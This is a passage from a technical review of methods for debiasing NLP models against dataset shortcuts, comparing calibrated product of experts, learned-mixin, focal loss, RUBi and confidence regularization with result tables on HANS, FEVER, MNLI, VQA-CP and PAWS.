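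Temperature scaling reduced the claim-only model's average calibration error on FEVER from 7.11 to 6.23, and Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 1.73. For the word-overlap model on MNLI, the two methods reduced the error from 9.83 to 7.70 and 4.47, respectively. The table shows how calibrating the biased model affected a BERT main model trained with the product of experts, averaged over five runs. In the last row, the biased model is a BERT trained on only 2,000 examples, which stands in for an unidentified bias.

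| Bias | Challenge set | Ordinary training | Product | With temperature scaling | With Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claim only | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 56.5% | 62.0% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| FEVER, claim only | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.9% | 65.9% | 66.4% | 69.1% |
| MNLI, word overlap | HANS | 61.2% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| MNLI, hypothesis only | Hard split, chosen by a classifier | 76.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
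| MNLI, hypothesis only | Hard split, chosen by word patterns | 72.6% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| MNLI, not identified | HANS | 61.2% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 70.7% |

The FEVER gains from Dirichlet calibration are the most convincing, at three to four points with standard deviations of about one. On HANS, the word-overlap gain of 2.6 points is smaller than the uncalibrated runs' standard deviation of 3.4. For the unidentified bias, Xiong and colleagues also used HANS itself to decide when to stop training, which may favour their method. The hypothesis-only model was already fairly well calibrated, at 3.01, and calibrating it made little difference on the hard splits.

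Better calibration may not fully explain the gains from the Dirichlet method. The method also made the biased models more accurate, raising the word-overlap model from 54.8% to 69.9%, and a more accurate model of the bias should improve the product too. Temperature scaling isolates the effect of confidence. It improved all six challenge-set results in the table, as predicted, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points. In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues stopped the Dirichlet calibration at various points and found that the main model's accuracy on the challenge sets fell as the biased model's calibration error grew. This agrees with the first theorem but has the same confound.

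The in-distribution results fit the second theorem well. The word-overlap model was overconfident, and calibrating it raised the main model's accuracy on MNLI from 82.8% to 83.9% with temperature scaling and 84.1% with the Dirichlet method, about the same as ordinary training. The model trained on 2,000 examples was also overconfident, and calibrating it raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.1% and 82.3%. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and calibrating it lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 82.9% and 82.7%. When Xiong and colleagues varied the temperature by hand from 0.7 to 1.5, less confident biased models gave better in-distribution accuracy.

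On FEVER, in-distribution accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.0% with temperature scaling but rose to 87.1% with Dirichlet calibration. Xiong and colleagues attribute such results to the different class frequencies in the FEVER training and development sets. The missing class prior may explain why this difference matters. A well-calibrated biased model's output reflects the class frequencies in the training set, so dividing by it leaves a main model that treats the classes as equally common, as they are in the development set.

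Calibration did not help when Xiong and colleagues repeated the experiment on images, with a biased model that could use only local texture. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs difficult for standard classifiers, the product scored 31.8% without calibration, 31.9% with temperature scaling and 30.5% with the Dirichlet method. They suggest that people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a bird, so the real evidence is decisive and calibration errors do less harm. This explanation is consistent with their first theorem, but they did not test it directly.

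The other exception was Learned-Mixin, a variant by Clark and colleagues in which the main model learns how much weight to give the biased model on each example. Calibrating the word-overlap model lowered Learned-Mixin's accuracy on HANS from 65.5% to 63.2% with temperature scaling and to 62.7% with the Dirichlet method. The theorems do not cover this variant because the learned weight changes the biased model's confidence after calibration.

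## Learning when to trust the biased model, and weighting examples directly

The product of experts uses the biased model's probabilities at full strength on every example. Its derivation assumes that, among examples with the same label, the shortcut is unrelated to the rest of the input. This assumption can fail in visual question answering. "No" is the usual answer to questions that begin "Is this a", but the rest of "Is this a photo or painting?" rules out that answer. Clark and colleagues therefore let the main model learn how much weight to give the biased model on each example. They compared this with a simpler method that gives less weight to examples the biased model gets right, without combining the two models' predictions.

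### Learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

Learned-mixin multiplies the biased model's log-probabilities by a number $g(x)$ before adding them to the main model's:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + g(x) \log b)$$

The main model computes $g(x)$ from its last hidden layer $h$ and a vector $w$, which it learns along with its other parameters:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{softplus}(w \cdot h) = \log(1 + e^{w \cdot h})$$

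Softplus turns any number into a positive one. Without it, $g$ could become negative, which would reverse the biased model's prediction by favoring the class it gave the lowest probability.

Multiplying log-probabilities by $g$ has the same effect as a softmax temperature of $1/g$. Suppose the biased model gives three classes probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. The first class's probability becomes 97% with $g = 2$ and 59% with $g = 0.5$. The method is the ordinary product when $g = 1$. When $g = 0$, all three classes get equal probability, so the main model trains as if there were no biased model.

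The last case is a problem, because nothing in the loss rules it out. If $P(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ in the training data, a sufficiently flexible main model can reach the lowest possible loss with any value of $g$, by learning

$$p_k \propto \frac{P(k \mid x)}{b_k^{\,g(x)}}$$

With $g = 0$ it reaches that loss by learning the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues found that this does sometimes happen.

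Their remedy, which they call Learned-Mixin +H, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_j z_j \log z_j$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. For the biased model above, it is 1.10 at $g = 0$, 0.64 at $g = 1$ and 0.16 at $g = 2$, so the penalty pushes $g$ away from zero. The entropy keeps falling as $g$ grows, even after the scaled probabilities have become more confident than the shortcut justifies. As with any overconfident biased model, the main model may then learn to treat the shortcut as evidence against the class it points to. The strength $\lambda$ therefore has to be large enough to keep $g$ away from zero but small enough to avoid this overconfidence. Clark and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 2.0. They chose these values on the test sets, which favors this method over the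 others in their comparison.

### Weighting by the biased model's success

The simpler method multiplies each example's ordinary loss by $1 - b_y$, where $b_y$ is the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. Clark and colleagues included it as a baseline. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson propose a more general version, debiased focal loss:

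$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues adapted their loss from focal loss, an earlier method that reduces the weight of examples a classifier already gets right. In their version, the weight comes from a second, biased classifier. They use $\gamma = 2$ unless they state otherwise. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the baseline of Clark and colleagues.

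| Biased model's probability for the correct label | Weight, $\gamma = 1$ | Weight, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

With $\gamma = 1$, an example that contradicts the shortcut ($b_y = 0.1$) counts 4.5 times as much as one that fits it ($b_y = 0.8$), and with $\gamma = 2$, about 20 times as much. No weight exceeds 1, so the average gradient also shrinks. Mathew computes weights from the biased model's confidence in its top class and divides each by the average weight to prevent this.

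Weighting and the product treat examples that fit the shortcut similarly, but they differ on the exceptions. In the earlier NLI example, "not" misleads the biased model into giving the correct label only 10% probability. The product raises the gradient on that label's logit from 0.8 to 0.96, while weighting with $\gamma = 1$ lowers it to 0.72. Weighting increases the relative influence of exceptions only because it shrinks the gradients of other examples more.

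The two methods also have different targets. With weights, the loss is lowest when

$$p_k \propto P(k \mid x)\,(1 - b_k)^{\gamma}$$

For two classes and $\gamma = 1$, weighting gives the main model the same target as the product does, because $1 - b_k$ is the probability of the other class. If a cue is right 70% of the time and there is no other evidence, the weighted class frequencies are proportional to $0.7 \times 0.3$ and $0.3 \times 0.7$, so the main model learns 50% for each class. For three classes the targets differ. If a cue is right 80% of the time, a debiased model should give the class it indicates a probability of 33%. Weighting with $\gamma = 1$ gives 47%, so the model still relies on the cue, while $\gamma = 2$ gives 16%, so the model treats the cue as evidence against the class. There is no reason to expect one value of $\gamma$ to be correct for every bias.

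### RUBi's mask

A third way to use the biased model comes from visual question answering. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) adds a question-only branch to the main model, trains the two together, and removes the branch after training. A logistic function turns the branch's output into a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and the mask multiplies the main model's scores. In the paper's example, the question is about the color of a banana, and the mask is highest for "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the mask reduces the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, and if it is green, the mask raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20.

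RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2, the re-split dataset whose common answers change between training and test, from 38.46% to 47.11% with the researchers' own architecture and from 39.74% to 44.23% with a standard one, BottomUpTopDown. On the ordinary VQA v2 validation set, accuracy fell from 63.10% to 61.16%. Cadene and colleagues also tried weighting without a biased model, by sampling the training questions so that all answers were equally common within each question type. This alone raised their architecture's accuracy to 42.11%, so the mask accounts for more than half of RUBi's gain over ordinary training.

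### Three planted biases

Clark and colleagues compared the methods first on MNLI with artificial cues, where they knew exactly what the shortcut was. They built three versions of the dataset by adding a token for one of the three labels to the start of each hypothesis:

- In *Indicator*, the token matches the correct label 80% of the time.
- In *Excluder*, it matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules one label out.
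- In *Dependent*, a second token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the first is reliable. For 80% of examples the end token is "0" and the first token matches the label with 90% probability. For the rest the end token is "1" and the first token is random.

The biased model receives only the first token, while the main model, a recurrent network, receives the whole input. The table gives accuracy when the cue is random, then accuracy when the cue works as it did in training. The last column is for a model trained with random cues, and shows the best result that debiasing could be expected to reach.

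| Bias | Ordinary | Weighting | Product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin with penalty | Random cues in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 69.36 / 86.49 | 75.44 / 82.74 | 76.27 / 81.32 | 76.29 / 81.35 | 76.77 / 77.65 | 78.94 / 78.94 |
| Excluder | 68.06 / 83.56 | 70.36 / 83.29 | 77.33 / 80.41 | 77.80 / 78.86 | 77.90 / 78.57 | 78.94 / 78.94 |
| Dependent | 63.23 / 87.90 | 69.81 / 85.50 | 71.85 / 84.98 | 75.75 / 77.70 | 75.79 / 76.65 | 78.86 / 78.86 |

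A model that ignores the cue should score the same in both tests, so the gap between its scores shows how much it still relies on the cue. On Indicator, the gap is 17 points with ordinary training, 7 with weighting, 5 with either the product or the learned-mixin, and close to zero with the penalty.

Weighting fails on Excluder because it uses only the probability of the correct label. The token rules out one label and the biased model splits its probability between the other two, so the correct label gets about 50% on almost every example. Nearly all the weights are therefore about 0.5, which makes the training almost the same as ordinary training. By the formula for the target, an input with no other evidence should get 33% for the excluded label. Weighting leaves it at about 5.5%, hardly better than the 3% that the cue itself implies. The product avoids this because it uses the whole distribution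 and so cancels the excluded label's low probability. Clark and colleagues conclude more generally that weighting needs at least a few examples free of the bias, but almost every example in Excluder contains the cue in equal strength.

The product has difficulty on Dependent because the biased model does not receive the end token, so it can only learn the first token's average reliability, about 79%. That is too high for the examples whose first token is random, which the main model can recognize from the end token. During training, the main model learned to subtract the biased model's expected prediction from its own output, which cancels the mistake in the combined prediction. The biased model is removed at test time, but the subtraction remains. On these examples, the main model gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%.

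Learned-mixin gave that label 34.5%. Its $g$ was nearly zero on examples with a random first token and averaged 1.91 on the others. A value above 1 makes sense for the second group because their first token is right 90% of the time, so the biased model's 79% is too low. Accuracy with a random cue rose from the product's 71.85% to 75.75%. The penalty added almost nothing because $g$ did not collapse on this dataset.

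### Results on existing datasets

Clark and colleagues then tested the methods on VQA-CP v2, HANS and two datasets for reading comprehension, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. One is Adversarial SQuAD, which adds to each passage a sentence that shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it. The other is TriviaQA-CP, which they built by removing either all questions about people or all questions about locations from the training data and testing on the removed questions.

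The number before each slash is the score on the challenge set, and the number after it is the score on ordinary test data. The paper does not give an ordinary score for VQA, so those scores come from the researchers' code repository, *bottom up attention vqa*. The VQA-CP and HANS scores are accuracy. SQuAD uses an F1 score based on the words the model's answer shares with the correct one, and TriviaQA counts exact matches.

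| Training | VQA-CP v2 | HANS, BERT | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP, locations | TriviaQA-CP, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.18 / 63.38 | 62.40 / 84.24 | 42.54 / 80.61 | 41.23 / 59.27 | 39.69 / 55.26 |
| Weighting | 40.06 / 62.41 | 69.19 / 83.54 | 41.55 / 80.59 | 40.14 / 59.18 | 39.96 / 55.38 |
| Product | 39.93 / 63.21 | 67.92 / 82.97 | 47.17 / 78.63 | 44.42 / 60.02 | 40.58 / 55.20 |
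| Learned-mixin | 48.69 / 63.26 | 64.00 / 84.29 | 42.25 / 80.39 | 41.15 / 61.64 | 41.31 / 56.08 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 52.05 / 56.35 | 66.15 / 83.97 | 51.84 / 75.94 | 47.77 / 57.74 | 44.37 / 54.83 |

Learned-mixin helped most on VQA-CP, where it gained more than nine points, compared with less than one for the product. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 42.33%. The learned $g$ also worked as intended, and its rank correlation with the biased model's expected performance on a question was 0.77. For example, $g$ was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the correct answer is the usual "no", and 0 for "Is this a photo or painting?"

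The repository's breakdown by answer type shows that nearly all of this gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.1% to 72.8%. The penalty's additional gain came mostly from questions about numbers, where accuracy rose from 14.6% to 31.1%. But the penalty also lowered accuracy on ordinary VQA data by seven points, while learned-mixin alone barely lowered it. With the penalty, accuracy on ordinary yes/no questions fell from 81.2% to 65.1%, below the 72.6% that the same method reached on VQA-CP's yes/no questions. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different training data. Still, a model that merely ignored the usual answer would not be expected to do better where that answer is usually wrong, so the penalty has probably taught the model to avoid it.

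The order is different on HANS, where simple weighting did best and the product came second, though the difference between them is too small to matter. Over eight runs, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 74.5% with weighting and from 60.6% to 71.5% with the product. Learned-mixin hardly improved on ordinary training. The biased model was a linear classifier with five word-overlap features. With the recurrent network in place of BERT, every method scored between 51% and 54%.

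The gains also look less impressive when HANS is split into its parts. On the items that test for shared words in any order, weighting raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailment from 49.0% to 77.4% but lowered it on entailment from 96.3% to 67.9%. Since half of the items are entailment, overall accuracy on this part did not change. The product lowered it by five points. The total improved because of the other two parts, where the whole hypothesis appears in the premise. BERT had almost always answered "entailment" there, and the gains on non-entailment exceeded the losses on entailment.

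Weighting did not improve reading comprehension, probably because of how the biased models were designed. For Adversarial SQuAD, the biased model scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question and gives every word in the sentence the same score. In a 20-word sentence, the word where the answer starts can therefore get a probability of at most 5%, so the example's weight is at least 0.95 even if the model picks the right sentence. The product gained almost five points, while learned-mixin gained nothing without the penalty because its $g$ fell to an average of 0.13. The penalty raised $g$ to 5.16 and the score by more than nine points, but it lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD by 4.7 points.

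These results depend on how closely the biased model matches the test. The biased model in the table ignores pronouns and numbers when it compares words, because Clark and colleagues knew that the misleading sentences never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. Without this filter, the product scored 44.41 and learned-mixin with the penalty scored 48.30.

The biased model for TriviaQA-CP uses a program that marks names, so it can learn which kinds of name tend to be the answer. If the training data has no questions about locations, the biased model learns that locations are rarely answers. As in SQuAD, learned-mixin needed the penalty to keep $g$ up, but scores on ordinary questions fell by only 1.5 points for locations and 0.4 for people. The gain may be smaller for people because the main model has difficulty telling people from organizations and other named groups, and so never learned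 a strong bias against people.

### Focal loss and the product in joint training

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared their focal loss with the product of experts and RUBi on text, mostly using BERT. They train the biased and main models jointly, but the biased model's loss doesn't update the parts they share. Otherwise, a shared sentence encoder would learn to pick out features such as "not", and the main model would inherit them. The biased model receives only the claim for FEVER and only the hypothesis for the hard splits. For HANS, it uses features of overlap and similarity between the sentences. The table again gives the challenge score first.

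| Training | FEVER-Symmetric | SNLI hard split | MNLI hard split | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.49 / 85.99 | 80.53 / 90.53 | 77.55 / 84.53 | 61.88 / 84.51 |
| RUBi | 57.60 / 86.23 | 80.62 / 90.69 | 78.63 / 85.17 | 61.76 / 84.53 |
| Focal loss | 64.02 / 83.07 | 83.01 / 89.57 | 78.92 / 84.85 | 69.26 / 83.95 |
| Product | 66.25 / 86.46 | 82.15 / 90.11 | 79.23 / 84.85 | 66.31 / 84.19 |

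RUBi's large gains on VQA-CP did not extend to the text datasets. Of the other two methods, the product of experts did better on FEVER-Symmetric and focal loss did better on HANS. Both beat the 61.6% that Schuster and colleagues had reached on FEVER-Symmetric by weighting examples so that no word or phrase in the claims would favor a label.

The HANS result for focal loss is close to the 69.19% that Clark and colleagues got with $\gamma = 1$, so it is fairly credible that weighting works for this bias. Focal loss also did less damage here, with accuracy between 85% and 94% on the three groups of entailment items. But accuracy was still only 24.3% on non-entailment items where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. With $\gamma = 3$, chosen by its HANS score to match how Clark and colleagues tuned the entropy penalty, overall HANS accuracy reached 71.95% and MNLI accuracy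 fell to 82.76%.

Debiasing reduced ordinary test accuracy much more when the main model was weaker. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained InferSent, an older recurrent network that encodes each sentence separately. Its accuracy on the SNLI hard split rose from 68.91% to 73.05% with focal loss and 73.69% with the product. On the ordinary test set, its accuracy fell from 84.24% to 73.54% with focal loss and 80.35% with the product. Increasing $\gamma$ for this model lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set but improved it on the hard split over a wide range of values. BERT is probably better than InferSent at finding other evidence when training discourages a shortcut.

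They also measured the correlation between each main model's loss and the biased model's loss across examples. Both methods lowered it. The product lowered it more on MNLI's hard split and focal loss lowered it more on HANS, which matches their accuracies.

#### Several biases at once

MNLI contains both telltale words in the hypothesis and the word-overlap bias, and removing one does not remove the other. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against the hypothesis-only bias, it did slightly worse on HANS than with ordinary training, scoring 60.43% with the product and 60.63% with focal loss. This conflicts with the large gains on HANS that He and colleagues got for BERT using a hypothesis-only model. Their debiased BERT trained for twice as long as their ordinary one, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both for three epochs. The conflict is further reason to suspect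 that longer training produced part of the earlier gain.

To treat both biases, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used one biased model for each. The product gains another factor, while joint focal loss averages the biased models' outputs before computing the weight. They didn't train a single biased model on all the features because it could also learn relations between the biases. The joint product scored 78.61% on the MNLI hard split and 68.04% on HANS, compared with 78.36% and 69.10% for joint focal loss. Both methods improved accuracy nearly as much as treating each bias alone, and accuracy on ordinary MNLI data hardly changed.

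#### Transfer to other NLI datasets

A method could improve a model's score on a challenge set without making the model better at inference in general. To check this, the researchers trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets, including science questions, paraphrases and sentences that test what a pronoun refers to. Both methods beat ordinary training on ten of them, focal loss by 0.7 to 1.7 points and the product by 0.2 to 3.8. The exceptions were the two MNLI sets, where the researchers had not expected an improvement because MNLI has much the same biases as SNLI.

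These gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers chose the debiasing strength for each dataset from seven values using that dataset's own development data, while ordinary training had no comparable setting to adjust. Some of the half-point improvements may come from this choice alone. Results with InferSent were similar, with focal loss beating ordinary training on ten datasets and the product beating it on nine.

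### Whether the weights last, and what they waste

Weights can also lose their effect during training. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, and once it does, the weights no longer determine which examples it gets wrong. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, this changed which class the networks predicted more often. After many epochs, the differently weighted networks made similar predictions, both for pictures of cats and dogs and for BERT on a paraphrase task. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments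 with consistent results.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain this with a proof. In a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples, every training step changes the parameters by a combination of the training inputs. The weights affect only how much each input contributes. If no input is a combination of the others, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the labels exactly. Training that reaches zero error therefore ends at the same model whatever the weights were. The paper extends the result to very wide neural networks and to weights that change during training, as long as they settle on values above zero. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably lower accuracy on the training data.

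The product is not clearly exempt. For two classes, let $m$ be the main model's logit for the correct class minus its logit for the wrong class $k$. The product's loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{b_k}{b_y}\, e^{-m}\right)$$

When $m$ is large, this is approximately $e^{-m}$ times $b_k / b_y$, and $e^{-m}$ is approximately the ordinary loss. So once the main model fits an example confidently, the product also weights that example's loss, by approximately $b_k / b_y$.

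The danger is probably small in the experiments above. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT for only three epochs, and the gains on HANS show that the weights still had an effect by then. It is more of a concern when training runs much longer.

Another objection is that these methods discard useful examples. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, point out that a biased model's success on an example doesn't prove that the main model would use the shortcut there. They took examples from MNLI and FEVER that both a biased model and an ordinary BERT classified correctly, removed one word at a time, and measured how much each removal lowered the score of the correct class. The two models relied on different words in about a third of the examples in three of the four settings and about half in the other. In one MNLI example, the biased model relied mostly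 on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the full phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. Two people who checked 1,000 examples largely agreed with the automatic measure.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving such examples less weight wastes training data. The criticism also applies to the product of experts, which weakens the gradient wherever the biased model succeeds. However, the two did not train a model with these examples at full weight, so how much this waste hurts the model is unknown, and they acknowledge that BERT may have used a different shortcut instead. Clark and colleagues had made a similar point about their own methods. They suggest that training would ideally block the shortcut and still require the main model to solve the easy examples another way, but this would need closer control over how the model reaches its answers.

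### Which method suits which bias

The probabilities that the biased model gives to the correct labels are worth checking before training a main model. If most are high and some are very low, as with a strong cue that has clear exceptions, weighting can separate the two groups. Word overlap in MNLI is the best example, and there the simplest method did as well as any. If the probabilities are all similar, because the cue only rules out a label or because the biased model spreads probability over many words, weighting amounts to ordinary training and the product is the better choice. The product is also the safer default for claim-only and hypothesis-only biases, where it gained about as much as focal loss or more on most tests and usually lost less in-distribution accuracy.

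Learned-mixin is worth its extra complexity when the shortcut's reliability varies and the rest of the input shows where the shortcut fails, as with question types in VQA. Its $g$ is easy to monitor during training, and an average near zero means the biased model has little effect. The entropy penalty can correct this, but its strength is hard to choose without examples in which the bias no longer holds. The product has no strength to set, so it can be used instead when such examples are unavailable. *DBR* (2025), a more recent debiasing method, still uses weighting, the product and learned-mixin as baselines on MNLI, FEVER and QQP.

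## Keeping every example but softening the teacher's labels

Example weighting, the product of experts and learned-mixin all weaken the training signal from examples that a biased model can solve. Utama and colleagues object that this wastes training data and makes the main model worse at ordinary examples, which contain a wider variety of inferences than any challenge set. They question whether a model that gains on HANS but loses on MNLI understands language better or has only acquired a different bias. They argue that a debiased model should stay accurate on easy examples even when those examples contain a shortcut.

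They found that a BERT model trained with the product of experts and a word-overlap biased model lost accuracy on MNLI mostly on examples that the biased model could solve. Multiplying the biased model's predictions back in at test time restored the lost accuracy, but made the HANS score as poor as it was before debiasing.

Utama and colleagues think this happened because the main model had too little incentive to learn another way of solving these examples. But the model may have been unable to learn another way, and without other evidence to replace the shortcut, in-distribution accuracy has to fall. In the planted-cue experiments of Clark and colleagues, even the ideal result was several points below ordinary training on test data where the cue still worked.

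### Confidence regularization step by step

Utama and colleagues call their method confidence regularization. They first train a BERT teacher and a biased model in the usual way. They then use the probability that the biased model gives to an example's correct label as that example's bias weight, $\beta$.

The next step changes the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives class $k$ the probability $t_k$, the new target is

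$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

The main model then trains on these targets with cross-entropy. The targets need computing only once, before this training starts.

The exponent acts as a temperature. The teacher's probabilities come from a softmax over its logits $z_k$, so $t_k^{\,1-\beta}$ is proportional to $e^{(1-\beta)z_k}$. That is a softmax with temperature

$$T = \frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

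Each example therefore gets its own temperature. The table shows what happens to a teacher's output of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

| Bias weight $\beta$ | Temperature | Target for the main model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.68, 0.19, 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.47, 0.28, 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.31 |

This method softens only the teacher's output, whereas Hinton's distillation also softens the student's. The main model always uses $T = 1$, so it learns to make less confident predictions on examples that can be solved with the shortcut.

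The correct label affects the target only through $\beta$. When the biased model is confidently wrong, $\beta$ is close to zero and the teacher's probabilities stay almost unchanged. When the biased model is confidently right, the target is nearly uniform. The product's gradient vanishes in that case, but this method's gradient can still be strong. If the main model gives the correct class 97% and the target is 47%, the gradient on that class's logit is 0.5, so training lowers the logit. "Keeping every example" slightly overstates what the method does, because an example with $\beta$ near 1 trains the main model to do little except lower its confidence.

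Softening also never changes how the teacher ranks the classes, which limits how much the targets alone can reduce bias. Take the earlier case of two equally common classes and a cue that is right 70% of the time, with no other evidence. The product with a calibrated biased model leads the main model to 50%, the unbiased answer. A calibrated teacher gives the cued class 70%. Softening lowers this to 56% on examples where the cue is right ($\beta = 0.7$) and 64% where it is wrong ($\beta = 0.3$). The average target is 59%, so the main model still leans toward the cue. If the teacher has memorized its training labels and gives each correct one 95%, the average drops to 53%. Utama and colleagues offer an intuition for the method but no derivation like the one from Bayes' rule, so the case for it has to come from experiments.

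### Results on MNLI and FEVER

In the main result, with word overlap as the bias, confidence regularization raised BERT's average accuracy on HANS over five runs from 61.1% to 69.1%, while accuracy on MNLI's matched development set stayed at 84.3%. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on MNLI's matched test set, and learned-mixin reached only 64.9% on HANS. Nearly all of the improvement from confidence regularization came from two parts of HANS. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% where it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. Where the two sentences only share words, it rose from 72.4% to 73.3%.

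The next table gives the results for hypothesis-only bias in MNLI and claim-only bias in FEVER. The last row shows the weighting method of Schuster and colleagues.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI hard split | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 76.8% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Learned-mixin | 80.5% | 79.2% | 83.1% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
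| Product | 83.5% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.6% | 78.3% | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| Weighting by claim phrases | – | – | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |

Confidence regularization has the best in-distribution accuracy in both cases, slightly better than ordinary training. But on the hard split it gains only half as much as product of experts. On FEVER, it has an advantage over product of experts and learned-mixin, which lose about 2.5 points of in-distribution accuracy. Weighting by claim phrases loses only 0.3 points and does at least as well on both challenge sets, so down-weighting does not always cause the loss in accuracy that Utama and colleagues describe.

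Their ablations test the two parts of the method separately. Self-distillation alone, with no biased model, raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4% and MNLI accuracy to 84.6%. The other ablation used the ordinary labels and weighted each example by the softened probability of its correct label, which gave 65.3% on HANS and 84.7% on MNLI. The two HANS gains, 3.3 and 4.2 points, nearly add up to the full method's 8.0. Since self-distillation accounts for 3.3 of those points, around 40% of the improvement on HANS needs no information about the bias.

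The weighting ablation down-weights biased examples without doing worse on MNLI, but its weights are mild. With the teacher output from the table above, an example with $\beta = 0.2$ counts 1.8 times as much as one with $\beta = 0.8$. Under the simplest weighting scheme, $1 - \beta$, it would count four times as much. Some of the trade-off may therefore come from how severely a method down-weights biased examples, and less from down-weighting itself.

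Utama and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On the matched MNLI development set, the error was 5.4 with their method, compared with 9.0 for ordinary training, 7.7 for product of experts and 9.9 for learned-mixin. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence improves its calibration whether or not it reduces the bias, so this is weak evidence about the bias. The HANS results are more relevant. On items where the hypothesis is a run of words from the premise but the right answer is non-entailment, the debiased model was less confident than ordinary BERT, and its confident predictions were more likely to be correct.

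### Quora questions, where most labels become too soft

The method did much worse on paraphrases. The table gives accuracy on QQP and on its challenge set PAWS, separately for duplicates (pairs with the same meaning) and non-duplicates.

| Training | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
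| Product | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

With confidence regularization, BERT still labels four out of five non-duplicates in PAWS as duplicates. Utama and colleagues describe the result as a balance point, since the other two methods gain more on non-duplicates only by losing over 25 points on duplicates. Part of the product's gain comes from answering "not a duplicate" more often. But the product made the better trade-off for this dataset if the two classes count equally. It raises average accuracy across the two classes of PAWS from 53.4% to 60.5%, while confidence regularization raises it only to 55.4%. On QQP, the same average falls by 3.3 points with the product and by 2.2 with confidence regularization.

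The loss on QQP comes from the strength of its bias. Word-overlap features alone can solve almost 80% of the QQP training examples, and on 53% of all examples the biased model is right with a confidence above 80%. On MNLI, the same kind of biased model is that confident on only 12%. A bias weight above 0.8 means a temperature above 5, which lowers a two-class target of 95% to below 65%. The main model therefore learns very little from more than half of the training set about which pairs are duplicates. It also has few exceptions to the bias from which to learn anything else, which probably explains the small gain on PAWS too.

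A further experiment fits this explanation. Utama and colleagues added up to 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data and tested on about 10,000 others. With all 2,500 added, confidence regularization reached 77.05% overall, compared with 71.63% for ordinary BERT. The product reached 93% on non-duplicates but did badly on duplicates. Confidence regularization can therefore make good use of counterexamples when the training data has enough of them, but adding them abandons the original aim of debiasing without examples from the challenge set.

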